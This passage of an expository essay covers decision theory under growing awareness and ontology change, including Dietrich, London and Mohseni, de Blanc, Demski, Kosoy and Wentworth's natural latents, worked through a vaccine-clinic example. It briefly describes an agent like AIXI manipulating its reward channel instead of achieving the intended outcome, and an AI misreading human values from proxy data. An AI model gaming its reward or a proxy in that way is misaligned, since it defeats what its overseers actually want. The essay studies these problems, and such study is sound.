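If Shafer is right, a manager who never thought about spoilage had no hidden utility for a spoiled delivery, and the staff have to create one. Savage's account fits better if the manager arrived at 0.8 by counting usable crates, because that count already made the distinction. Which account applies depends on what the person had considered, so it may differ from one split to the next.

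Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018) keeps most of Savage's theory but removes some of its least realistic assumptions. To derive utilities, Savage requires every outcome to have an option that produces it in all circumstances. In his omelette example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. One possible outcome is a good six-egg omelette, so the cook has to rank the real options alongside an impossible one that produces this omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

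Savage's theory needs, for each outcome, an option that guarantees it, and splitting outcomes makes this harder to satisfy. A delivery can count as "arrived" whether or not the lorry's cooler works, but "arrived usable" may be impossible if the cooler fails, and the theory would still need an option that guarantees it.

Gaifman and Liu prove that two options with guaranteed outcomes, one better than the other, are enough to assign a utility to every outcome that some option has a real chance of producing. The proof assumes that each option has finitely many possible outcomes. They also prove that a countable collection of events is enough and need not be a sigma-algebra, and they build one from a series of growing finite models. People can therefore add distinctions, such as the results of further coin tosses, as they go instead of starting with an enormous set of events.

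However, this construction refines the circumstances but not the set of outcomes. Gaifman and Liu also note that preferences in a finite model usually restrict the utilities without determining them. Their theory needs a less elaborate grand world than Savage's, but it doesn't show how to divide the value of "arrived".

### Dietrich's rules for changing awareness

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, lets the outcomes change too. The theory has one partition for outcomes and another for circumstances outside the person's control. Both can vary with the context, which might be a moment in time or a way of presenting the decision. The partitions may also leave out possibilities. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power station on an island might overlook tsunamis, or think of "a tsunami" without distinguishing the directions it could come from.

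A person can represent an option in a given context only if, under that option, circumstances in the same cell lead to outcomes in the same cell. This is the measurability condition with one partition of circumstances and another of outcomes. Suppose the lorry always arrives, and its crates are usable exactly when its cooler works. When the only relevant outcome is "arrived", the clinic can represent "use the lorry" without mentioning the cooler. Once it splits "arrived" into usable and spoiled, it can represent that option only if it also distinguishes a working cooler from a broken one.

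Dietrich adapts Savage's axioms to cover preferences in different contexts. One of them implies, for example, that if two options have the same results in dry weather, the choice between them should not depend on whether the person distinguishes one kind of dry weather or seventeen. Preferences satisfy Dietrich's six axioms if and only if they maximise expected utility in every context and the numbers follow three rules:

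- Between any two contexts, the utilities of the outcomes they share differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant.
- The probabilities of the events they share all change by the same factor.
- Some events, such as the results of coin tosses, keep the same probability in every context, and there are enough of them to divide the possibilities into parts as improbable as we like.

With only one context, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

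The rule for utilities excludes some natural ways of scoring outcomes. Suppose someone divides amounts from 0 to 100 into four equal ranges and scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. If they then split the third range in two and score by rank again, the top range's score rises from 4 to 5. The gap in score between the second range and the top was twice the gap between the lowest and the second, and now it is three times that gap. Multiplying the old scores by one number and adding another cannot produce this change.

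But the rule doesn't restrict the new outcomes. Suppose the clinic's old model assigns 0.8 to "arrived", 0.5 to "borrowed a few doses" and 0 to "nothing". After "arrived" is split, borrowing can stay at 0.5 and nothing at 0, while a usable delivery gets 0.4 and a spoiled one 0.1. Both kinds of delivery are now worse than borrowing, although "arrived" was better. Dietrich calls this a dynamic dominance violation, and the axioms permit it.

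To exclude such violations, Dietrich defines a "classical" version of the theory, in which the utility of a coarse outcome is always the average of fixed utilities at the most detailed level. For the crate, this restores the equation 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.8, which preserves the old value of "arrived" but doesn't determine the new values a and b, since all three pairs in the first table satisfy it. Dietrich doubts that the classical version is realistic, because someone who could average over all those details could presumably think in terms of them.

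### Probabilities after a split

The probabilities may also need revising. According to Dietrich, Ahn and Ergin (2010) studied people whose probabilities depend on how the possibilities are described. In the simplest version, each possibility has a fixed weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight. Suppose the clinic gives a weight of 6 to the lorry arriving on time, 3 to it arriving late and 1 to it breaking down. The clinic then splits breakdowns into engine failures, with weight 1, and burst tyres, with weight 2. The probability of a breakdown rises from 0.1 to 0.25. "On time" falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and "late" from 0.3 to 0.25, so their ratio is still two to one.

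Descriptions can also lower the probability someone assigns to an event. Dietrich gives the example of someone who thinks war between two countries is likely, then asks which of them would attack and finds each answer implausible.

Karni and Vierø (2013) found that when someone discovers new options or outcomes, the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same, a rule called reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary Bayesian learning also keeps the ratios between the possibilities that remain after someone rules others out. If "usable" and "spoiled" have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the clinic adds "stolen" with a probability of 0.1, the old probabilities become 0.72 and 0.18, which keeps their ratio at 4 to 1.

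In both theories, only the probabilities change. Dietrich shows that utilities may have to change too, and that choosing suitable scales cannot always prevent this. If three contexts overlap in pairs, matching the utility scales of the first and second, and then of the second and third, can leave the third mismatched with the first.

Keeping the old ratios isn't always reasonable. Suppose the staff realise for the first time that a lorry's cooler can fail. They should probably become less confident that a crate is usable, which changes the ratio of usable to spoiled. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether the usual advice to leave unaffected beliefs alone extends to becoming aware of a new possibility. In a talk on the work, Stefánsson argued that reverse Bayesianism doesn't hold in general and that only a more restricted principle does. Dietrich's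 rule covers only events made up of cells that both contexts share. If staff split "usable" and "spoiled" by whether the cooler worked, neither old cell survives, so the rule allows the ratio to change.

It can also be unclear which old possibility a new one belongs to. Suppose staff know of two suppliers, North, which uses red labels, and South, which uses blue. They think a crate is equally likely to come from either, so "from North" and "red label" both have a probability of 1/2. Then they realise there may be a third supplier that also uses red labels. They can't keep both "from North" and "red label" as probable as "blue label", because "red label" now includes crates from the third supplier as well as those from North.

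Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's 2021 counterexamples by separating two stages. People first revise the set of possibilities they are aware of, then extend their probabilities to the new set.

The same separation would help with utilities. We assumed that the old outcome "arrived" covered both usable and spoiled crates. If the manager had only usable crates in mind, a usable delivery is worth 0.8 and the old model contains no information about a spoiled one. The averaging equation would then be wrong, even if staff estimated the percentages carefully.

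### Refining options

*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts that considering more things explicitly can change a choice, which is impossible on Savage's view, and recommends enlarging small worlds over time. One objection is that someone who does this could commit to one option when they would have chosen another after further thought, and that taking both would guarantee a loss. The paper replies that nobody would take the second option after committing to the first.

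London and Mohseni make the stronger claim that people should expect to benefit from refining their values. Their theorem applies when a person splits an option into versions and can then choose between them. Suppose the clinic's best option is "order a crate", which it values at 0.45. The manager then realizes that this option covers two couriers. The manager expects one to turn out to be worth 0.60 and the other 0.30, but doesn't know which, and thinks the clinic is equally likely to use either. The average is 0.45, but once the manager works out which courier is better, the clinic can choose it and get 0.60.

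For the general result, let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities that the two versions will have after reflection, and let q be the probability of the first version given the original option. London and Mohseni assume that the option's current utility equals the expected value of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂. They also assume that the person's uncertainty about the results is spread continuously, so u₁ and u₂ are equal with probability zero. The larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any average that gives weight to both, so the expected utility of the better version is greater than the current utility of the best option.

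The proof of this theorem depends on being able to pick the better part of a split, so the theorem doesn't apply to splitting "arrived". The clinic can't choose "arrived usable", only a courier, and must accept that courier's mix of usable and spoiled crates. Distinguishing the two outcomes may still help it choose a courier.

The proof also treats the utilities after reflection as correct. Suppose the two couriers are really equally good, and reflection only adds random errors, averaging zero, to the manager's estimates. Both assumptions can still hold, and the courier with the higher estimate will on average look better than "order a crate" did, but the clinic gains nothing by choosing it. Someone who relies on the theorem needs a reason to think that reflection makes their judgements more accurate.

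If each refinement has a cost, London and Mohseni recommend continuing until the next expected gain is smaller than the cost. They assume that the gains keep shrinking, which isn't always true of distinctions. In the earlier example with coloured stickers, the second colour added 8 and the third added 13. If each extra colour cost 10, someone following the rule wouldn't add the second colour, although adding both would leave a profit of 1. The stickers distinguish crates, but distinctions between options could combine in the same way.

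The proof holds whether reflection changes people's values or teaches them facts about their options. London and Mohseni argue that learning about values has a separate benefit when people are in conflict. In their example, an arborist and a baker are at first indifferent between dividing an orange and fighting for it. Once they distinguish two ways of dividing it, both prefer giving the arborist the fruit and the baker the rind to fighting, but prefer fighting to the reverse division.

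Suppose the arborist places 90% of the orange's value in the fruit and 10% in the rind, and the baker does the opposite. Cutting the orange in half gives each of them 0.5, while giving the arborist the fruit and the baker the rind gives each 0.9. London and Mohseni prove that in a standard model of bargaining, both sides gain on average from distinguishing the parts if there is some chance that they value them differently. In a particular case, one side may gain more than the other. If the arborist instead valued the fruit and rind equally, the model would still give the arborist the fruit, worth 0.5, and the baker the rind, worth 0.9.

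Another of their theorems covers zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player splits an option, both can expect to do better, provided they reach the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the split changes the two players' payoffs independently, since independent changes almost never cancel exactly. London and Mohseni acknowledge that chess and poker stay zero-sum however finely the players describe their moves.

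Refining the model can also remove the need for a difficult judgement. Suppose ordering a crate is better for patients and borrowing doses is better for the budget. If one way of ordering turns out to be better on both counts, the clinic can choose it without deciding how much money a patient's health is worth. London and Mohseni show that this is possible under their assumptions, but they don't show that it is likely.

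### Expecting preferences to change

In another talk, Stefánsson argued that rationality places hardly any general constraints on how people respond to new possibilities, but strict ones on how they expect to respond. London and Mohseni describe two principles from his work with Steele. Under awareness reflection, a person's current probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after their awareness grows. Under preference awareness reflection, they should not expect their ranking of options to change.

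A bet shows why awareness reflection is appealing. Suppose someone thinks a crate is usable with probability 0.8 but is sure that considering new possibilities will lower this to 0.7. They should be willing to pay 0.80 now for a ticket that pays 1 if the crate is usable, and to sell it back later for 0.70. If they made both trades, they would lose 0.10 whether or not the crate is usable.

London and Mohseni say that their model also satisfies preference awareness reflection. That is right if "expect" refers to averages. They assume that the average future utility of each old option equals its current utility, so the average difference between two old options stays the same. But a ranking can be very likely to change even when the average difference doesn't. Suppose ordering a crate is worth 0.50 and borrowing doses is worth 0.49. Reflection has a 90% chance of lowering the value of ordering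 to 0.45 and a 10% chance of raising it to 0.95, while the value of borrowing stays the same. The average value of ordering is still 0.50, but the clinic can be 90% sure that it will soon rank borrowing above ordering.

The clinic has no reason to switch to borrowing now, because the small chance that ordering is worth 0.95 makes up for the likely fall in its value. But it does have a reason to reflect before choosing, since it would then borrow 90% of the time and order 10% of the time, for an average of 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.536. All of the gain over 0.50 comes from cases where the ranking changes. A rule against thinking such a change likely would therefore conflict with a good reason to reflect, while the rule about averages does not.

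In the orange example, the two people can be sure they will form new preferences without expecting any old one to change. They had no preference between the two divisions because they had not distinguished them.

The two principles restrict what staff may expect before they compare a spoiled delivery with a usable one, but not what they may conclude, so neither principle selects a pair of utilities for the crate. All three pairs in the first table give "arrived" an average of 0.8, so staff could be certain beforehand of settling on any one of them without violating either principle. They could also end up with 0.5 for a usable delivery and 0 for a spoiled one, which average 0.4, if they had thought this possible beforehand and other possible results were high enough to balance it.

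## When the new model does not contain the old one

When staff split "arrived" into usable and spoiled deliveries, they know that both new outcomes belong to the old one. When they replace the model instead, they may not know which new states correspond to which old ones, or whether any do. Someone has to work that out before any utility can carry over.

An agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own observations, because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, which always tries to maximise the values on its reward channel. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate the channel instead of making those changes. For example, a clinic that scored itself by the heat-sensitive stickers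 on its crates could get full marks by replacing the stickers.

### Matching states by their predictions

De Blanc's procedure applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the hidden state changes with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent sees a signal whose probabilities depend only on the new state. The matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and the matrix A holds the probability of each signal in each state. The old model (marked 0) and the new one (marked 1) can have different states but must have the same actions and signals.

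Two maps link the models. The first, φ, gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. The second goes from old states to new ones, and de Blanc writes it φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, take one step there and translate the result back. De Blanc looks for the maps that make such detours as accurate as possible in both directions. They minimise

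Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sums run over actions. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in each signal term, which gives the products the wrong dimensions. This version follows the paper's text.) D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another, added up over states. If something is certain to happen and the prediction gave it probability p, the divergence is −log p. That is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

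A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps until no small change helped. Different starts led to different results, and the table shows the best of ten. The last column is for a goal de Blanc didn't consider, standing in the old third cell:

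| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as most people would expect. The other goal is ambiguous, because the old third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no cell in the longer corridor is both. The map selects the cell one step from the right end. If the agent wanted to reach a door two steps from the left end, it will now walk one cell past the door. The formula doesn't include utility, so the reason for the goal doesn't affect the match.

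Even the best maps predict some steps badly. A step left from the new middle cell always leads to new cell 2. In the old model, that middle cell translates to old cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so a step left leads to old cell 1 or 2. Translating back gives new cell 1 a probability of 0.51 and the correct cell, new cell 2, only 0.36. De Blanc's observation that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it holds for the two ends, but the new middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

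A bisimulation requires matching states to give the same signals after every sequence of actions, so no cell in the old corridor matches any cell in the new one. The distances from a cell to the two ends always add up to three steps in the old corridor and four in the new one, so walking to both ends distinguishes any old cell from any new one. Some cells do match under De Blanc's looser standard, but it preserves predictions only approximately and checks only one step at a time. For example, three steps right from the left end reach the right end in the old model but stop one cell short of it in the new one.

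The procedure also ignores the names of states, because de Blanc wants only the structure of the models to count. Structure alone may not determine which old state matches which new one. Suppose a sealed crate contains either measles or polio vaccine, no action will ever reveal which, and a donor wants it to be measles vaccine. A new model also has two states for the contents, but describes them by the vaccines' proteins. Matching "measles" with either new state fits the predictions equally well, and the wrong match reverses the donor's preference.

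De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or means of acting change, when the two models have different time steps, and when quantities are continuous. He would also like to treat uncertainty about which model is correct like uncertainty about the state within a model. A designer could then use a single model and assign utilities to only some of its states, but the agent would need a way to generalise to the others, and de Blanc doesn't have one. He suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

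### Utility without complete worlds

The agent with a temperature goal has a problem partly because we assumed that utility is a function of complete physical states. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against this assumption, which he calls reductive utility. If the universe is made of quarks and someone values beauty, a reductive utility function has to contain a complete procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks. It also has to be rewritten whenever physicists replace quarks with something else in their theories.

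Demski prefers the framework of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which probabilities and values belong to events the agent can think about. Tables and chairs then have the same standing as quarks. A world is an event so specific that it settles every question. Such events may not exist, and the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms rule them out by assuming that every event can be divided further. The only constraint on values is that an event's value must be the weighted average of the values of its parts, as in Jeffrey's formula.

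One of Demski's examples is a button that is worth 10 if someone ever presses it and −10 if nobody ever does. A program that reads a complete history day by day can never output −10, because someone might press the button the next day. This utility function therefore isn't computable. But an agent that works with events needs only a probability that someone will press the button. Suppose it gives "never" a probability of 1/2, the first day 1/4, the second day 1/8 and so on. The expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two.

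In a review posted below Demski's essay, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy agrees that changing ontologies are a real problem but thinks the essay only hints at a solution. The framework doesn't specify what language the agent forms propositions in, or how the values of those propositions should change with evidence. Kosoy also doubts that working with events makes computation much easier. Suppose a machine presses the button on day n if a randomly chosen computer program halts after n steps. We can simulate the machine for as many days as we like, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that it ever presses the button. Demski later said that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that most of the insights were Jeffrey's.

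When the clinic gets a new model that lists the concentration of each molecule in the vaccine, the events framework lets it keep "usable" as an event alongside "the concentration of the active ingredient is above 80", and go on valuing "usable" at 1. If 95% of crates with concentrations above 80 are usable, and a spoiled crate is worth 0, then the new event is worth 0.95. The framework assumes that the agent can supply conditional probabilities like this 95%, which serve as bridge laws between the old terms and the new ones.

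### Fixed terms and changing physics

Kosoy instead proposes keeping the utility function in its original macroscopic terms while the agent learns more detailed models of how the things named by those terms behave. A formal version appears in Kosoy's review of *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), an essay about whether the terms in a person's model refer to anything outside it.

The starting point is a fixed "ontological model" whose states have utilities. It deliberately gives ranges of probabilities for what happens next instead of exact ones. Each hypothesis the agent considers is a more detailed model with its own states and an interpretation map, ι, that sends each detailed state to a state in the ontological model. The detailed model's predictions, once translated by ι, must fit within the ranges. If r gives the reward for each state in the ontological model, the reward for a detailed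 state s is r(ι(s)).

The clinic's ontological model might contain only the states "usable" and "spoiled", and allow a usable crate to spoil on any day with any probability from 0 to 1. A chemist's hypothesis could have a state for each concentration from 0 to 100, with ι sending 80 and above to "usable". The agent can then learn how heat affects the concentration without changing its objective. Since the reward depends only on the original state, crates at 81 and 99 are equally good. If the clinic comes to think stronger vaccine is better, it has to change the ontological model.

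This approach assumes that the original terms apply in every hypothesis, so a designer has to choose terms that are loose enough. De Blanc's four-cell corridor would be too rigid, because there is no exact map to it from the five-cell one. A model with only "left end", "right end" and "in between" fits both corridors if a step from "in between" may or may not reach an end. The goal of standing at the right end is then well defined from the start, although the model cannot express a goal about the third cell.

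The agent also needs the right interpretation map. A rival hypothesis could have the same chemistry but a map on which a crate is usable at concentrations of 60 or more. If staff can measure concentrations but never see independent signs of whether a crate is usable, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no evidence will favour either. Kosoy lists ambiguity between indistinguishable hypotheses as an open question for this approach.

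Demski responded that an agent with such loose beliefs might be too cautious. If its model put no limits on what could happen below the level of everyday objects, the agent might fear that any unusual experiment would destroy the world. Kosoy answered that the agent's hypotheses are refinements of the loose model and have much less of this uncertainty, and Demski accepted that answer.

Demski did not accept that people's values can be stated in one fixed set of terms. In one of his examples, an economist's model contains individuals who each value only their own pleasure, while another model contains good and bad "energy" between people. Someone who finds value in both has to work out how to combine them, and Demski sees no reason to assume this work ever ends. Kosoy replied that no mathematical theory of ideal agents needs to reconcile such views. People's preferences are only partly coherent,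 so Kosoy would treat them as changing over time and have an AI learn how they change.

Kosoy's approach seems better for someone designing a machine with a known purpose, because it gives the machine a definite utility function under every hypothesis the machine can consider. It is less suitable for people who are still deciding what "usable" should cover, because they would have to choose the terms before learning the facts that might change their minds.

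### The pointers problem

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly. Until someone tests the vaccine, the crate's condition is latent, and the clinic infers it from where the crate spent the night. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values mostly concern latent variables in people's own models, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches our eyes. People had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

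People also want these things to be true, not just to seem true. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. You would mind if someone removed the plaque just before launch, even if you never found out. So values seem to depend on the actual state of the world, but through high-level concepts that may not match anything in it. Wentworth's example of such a concept is a ghost. A person may want ghosts really to be happy, not just to believe they are, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that wish.

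The pointers problem is to determine which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. Kosoy finds it very similar to de Blanc's problem. The main difference is that de Blanc considers one agent whose model changes, while Wentworth considers a person and an AI system meant to help them.

Suppose the AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They rank worlds with news photographs of mass graves low, but they don't notice killings that produced no photographs. The AI may conclude that people want killings to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could predict the effects of those actions, and their model may have no way to represent some actions.

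If the AI adopts the person's model and that model is wrong, it will make bad predictions. But a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about. Observing the person's choices doesn't solve this, because people choose based on their estimates of the latent variables rather than the variables themselves. Their choices also don't show how much they value things they can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. Kosoy thinks the dilemma is less severe than it looks because people learn, so a person's model is better seen as a set of hypotheses, and their values should already apply to all of them.

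### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a latent variable in one model is sure to have a counterpart in another. The models must give the same probabilities for two observable parts of the world, and each must contain latent variables that fully explain how those parts are related.

Suppose two boxes of vaccine travel in the same lorry. Each has a sticker that turns black if the lorry's cooler fails, and each may also get dented, independently of the other box and of the cooler. In the clinic's model, the latent variable is whether the cooler failed. It has two properties:

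- Mediation: once we know the variable's value, the two boxes are independent. If we know whether the cooler failed, nothing about the first box helps us predict the second.
- Redundancy: either box alone is enough to determine the variable, because each has a sticker.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. The theorem guarantees that such a variable is a function of the latent variables in any other model that meets the conditions. For example, the courier's model might have no variable for "the cooler failed", but have one with the values "no fault", "broken fan" and "leak". If either fault makes the cooler fail, the clinic can work out its own variable from the courier's.

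There has to be a counterpart because the stickers never differ. The boxes are independent given the courier's variable, so if that variable left it uncertain whether the cooler had failed, the stickers would sometimes differ, as two separate coin tosses do. The courier's variable must therefore determine whether the cooler failed.

Among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents have this guarantee. The courier could use a complete description of the first box as the latent variable, which satisfies mediation trivially because it leaves nothing about the first box uncertain. The clinic's variable can be a function of that description only if the first box alone determines it. The same argument applies to the second box, so each box alone must determine the clinic's variable, which is the redundancy condition.

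Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it precisely from any one of many small regions, and once we know it, regions far enough apart are roughly independent. This helps with de Blanc's agent that has to maintain a temperature. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about two regions of the gas and explains how they are related, temperature must be recoverable from it, whether or not the model mentions atoms.

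### Variables that translate and variables that matter

The clinic cares whether the vaccine is usable. Suppose each box has a 50% chance of spoiling if the cooler fails, never spoils otherwise, and looks the same from the outside either way. The condition of the first box is then not a natural latent, because the second box doesn't determine it. The courier's model may contain only the cooler's faults. The clinic can work out from these that a box has a 50% chance of being usable after the cooler fails, but not whether it is usable.

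In the exact case, the theorem implies that if two observable parts have a natural latent, a latent variable is guaranteed to translate if and only if it is a function of that natural latent. A function of the natural latent translates because the natural latent does. Conversely, a variable that is guaranteed to translate must be readable from either part alone, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent determines every such variable. A utility function therefore has a guaranteed translation only if it is constant on each of the natural latent's cells. An objective that depends only on the cooler meets this condition, but the clinic's objective does not.

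Translation may still be possible when the test fails. The courier may happen to record whether the vaccine spoiled, or the clinic may find another pair of observations, such as two laboratory tests of the same vial, for which the vaccine's condition is a natural latent. Which variables are natural depends on the pair of observations. Some pairs have only a trivial natural latent, a constant, and others have none.

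In real cases the conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits of uncertainty. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same again. The two batches are independent given the bias, and they usually have the same majority result. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

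A translation with a small error in bits can still lose a distinction that matters a great deal. If one crate in a thousand is contaminated, the uncertainty about whether a given crate is contaminated is only 0.011 bits, so a translation with an error of 0.12 bits could leave out contamination completely. The error measure ignores utility, as de Blanc's does, so a bound on the error in bits doesn't limit how much utility is lost.

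The requirement that the models agree about observations is also restrictive, because people usually replace a model when a new one makes better predictions. The theorem's allowance for errors doesn't extend to this requirement. De Blanc's two corridors disagree about what the agent will see after three steps right from the left end, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as a whole. *Natural Latents* applies the theorem only to the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. That is enough for temperature under ordinary conditions, but the hardest questions about an old goal may arise where the predictions differ.

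Part of the wider theory had a flawed proof. An earlier definition of natural latents requires less than redundancy, only that once we have seen one part of the world, the other part adds nothing to what we know about the variable. A reader's example is the temperature of a bathroom, which affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. If you can learn as much about the temperature from either sign alone as from both together, the temperature can qualify, even though neither sign reveals it exactly. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell argued in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that whenever a variable approximately meets this weaker definition, some variable also meets the stronger one with a comparable error. In the bathroom, that variable would be roughly whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog.

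In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred and Jeremy describe working through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw in one step. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair that step, but a new proof followed in August 2026. The translation theorem was never in doubt, because it uses the stronger definition, but the flaw affected how widely people could expect to find variables that the theorem covers.

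It is less clear how many of the things people care about are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This is evidence that concepts often converge, but many of those networks learned from text and photographs that people produced, so we may learn little from them about a mind with different sources of information. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (Wentworth, 2024) describes natural latents as a low-level tool. Everyday concepts such as cars and trees would need more complicated structures that combine several latents, and those structures were still being worked out.

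### When an old distinction corresponds to nothing

Sometimes part of the old model has no counterpart in the new one. Suppose a family has enough food either to leave some at a shrine or to feed its neighbours. Its objective gives 6 points if the ghosts of its ancestors are content and 4 if the neighbours have enough to eat. The family believes the ghosts are content exactly when there is food at the shrine, so it leaves the food there. If the family then stops believing in ghosts, nothing in its new model corresponds to the ghosts being content.

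De Blanc's procedure would not reveal that anything was missing. The new model has the state "food at the shrine" where the old one had "food at the shrine and content ghosts". Both models make the same predictions about what the family will see, and their states match one to one. De Blanc requires his procedure to use a perfect match when one exists, so food at the shrine gets all 6 points and the family keeps leaving food for ghosts it no longer believes in.

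Averaging gives the opposite result if we decide that nothing in the new model corresponds to the ghosts. Each new state could then count as an even mix of "content" and "not content", which adds 3 points to both options, so the shrine scores 3 and the neighbours score 7. The ghosts no longer affect the choice because, like the donated crate, they add the same amount to both options. The family may want this result, but it follows from the choice of an even mix, not from anything they have said.

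In Demski's framework, the answer depends on what the family had already considered. If it always thought there might be no ghosts, it may already have a value for "there are no ghosts, and there is food at the shrine". If the possibility never occurred to the family, it has no such value and needs to make a new judgement.

The family could also abstain from ranking options whose order depends on the missing distinction. Let x be the value of leaving food at the shrine now that there are no ghosts, somewhere between 0 and 6. Leaving food at the shrine scores x and giving it to the neighbours scores 4, so their order depends on x and the family does not rank them. The family can still choose to do both if it can borrow enough food, because that scores x + 4, which is at least as good as either alone whatever x is. If it can't borrow enough, it still has to do something with the food, and continuing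 its old habit would leave the neighbours hungry.

Asking can be worth the delay. Suppose the family thinks that, after discussing the offering, it is equally likely to value it at 6, as a mark of respect for the dead, or at 0. If it chooses now, the neighbours are the better option, because they score 4 and the shrine scores 3 on average. If it discusses the offering first, it will choose the shrine half the time, scoring 6, and the neighbours half the time, scoring 4. That averages 5, which is 1 point more than choosing now, so the discussion is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 1 point.

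This calculation assumes that the family can understand the question and that the discussion improves its judgement. Both assumptions are plausible for ghosts and food. Wentworth notes that even the idea of genetic engineering might not fit a premodern thinker's model of the world. Someone who wanted that thinker's opinion would first have to teach them the new model, and the answer might depend on the teacher.

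## Testing whether a model draws the needed distinctions

People can check whether a model suits an objective without first finding the best possible partition. These five steps run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Build pairs of states that differ in one feature, and ask whether the objective ranks them differently. The model should separate every pair that it does.
2. Measure the spread of utility in each cell, from its worst state to its best.
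3. Check whether the mix of states within a cell changes between options.
4. Check whether the states in a cell have the same chances of reaching each cell, under every action.
5. Rank a sample of options by the model's scores and by their true expected utilities, and add up what the disagreements would cost.

To run the test on the crate, suppose it is usable this evening and equally likely to be in the fridge or on the shelf. As in the first example, a usable crate survives the night with probability 0.9 in the fridge and 0.4 on the shelf. Staff are considering three coarse models. The condition model doesn't record location, so it gives every usable crate the average chance of surviving, 0.65. The location model assigns 0.9 to its fridge cell and 0.4 to its shelf cell. The combined model records condition and location but not the label.

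| Option | True score | Condition model | Location model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge overnight | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| shelf overnight | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| leave it where it is | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| shelf overnight, replace contents in the morning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The eight states give 12 pairs that differ in one feature, and the objective ranks one state above the other only in the four pairs that differ in condition. In the last row below, a reversal loses the difference between the two true scores. A tie loses half of it, because someone who picks at random will be wrong half the time.

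| Step | Condition model | Location model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Condition pairs that the model merges | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2. Largest spread of utility in a cell | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Largest change in a cell's mix | 100 points | 60 points | 0 |
| 4. Largest difference in the chance of reaching a cell | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Reversals and ties among six pairs of options | 0 and 3 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
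| Total cost of reversals and ties | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |

Steps 2 and 3 belong together, because a changing mix affects a cell's average utility only if the states in the cell differ in utility. All the usable crates are in the fridge under one option and on the shelf under another, but they are equally good in the morning, so the average stays the same. In the location model, the share of shelf crates that are usable rises from 40% to 100% when staff replace the contents. With a spread of 1, that shift can cause an error of up to 0.6, which is exactly how much the model undervalues the fourth option.

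### What each step needs and can miss

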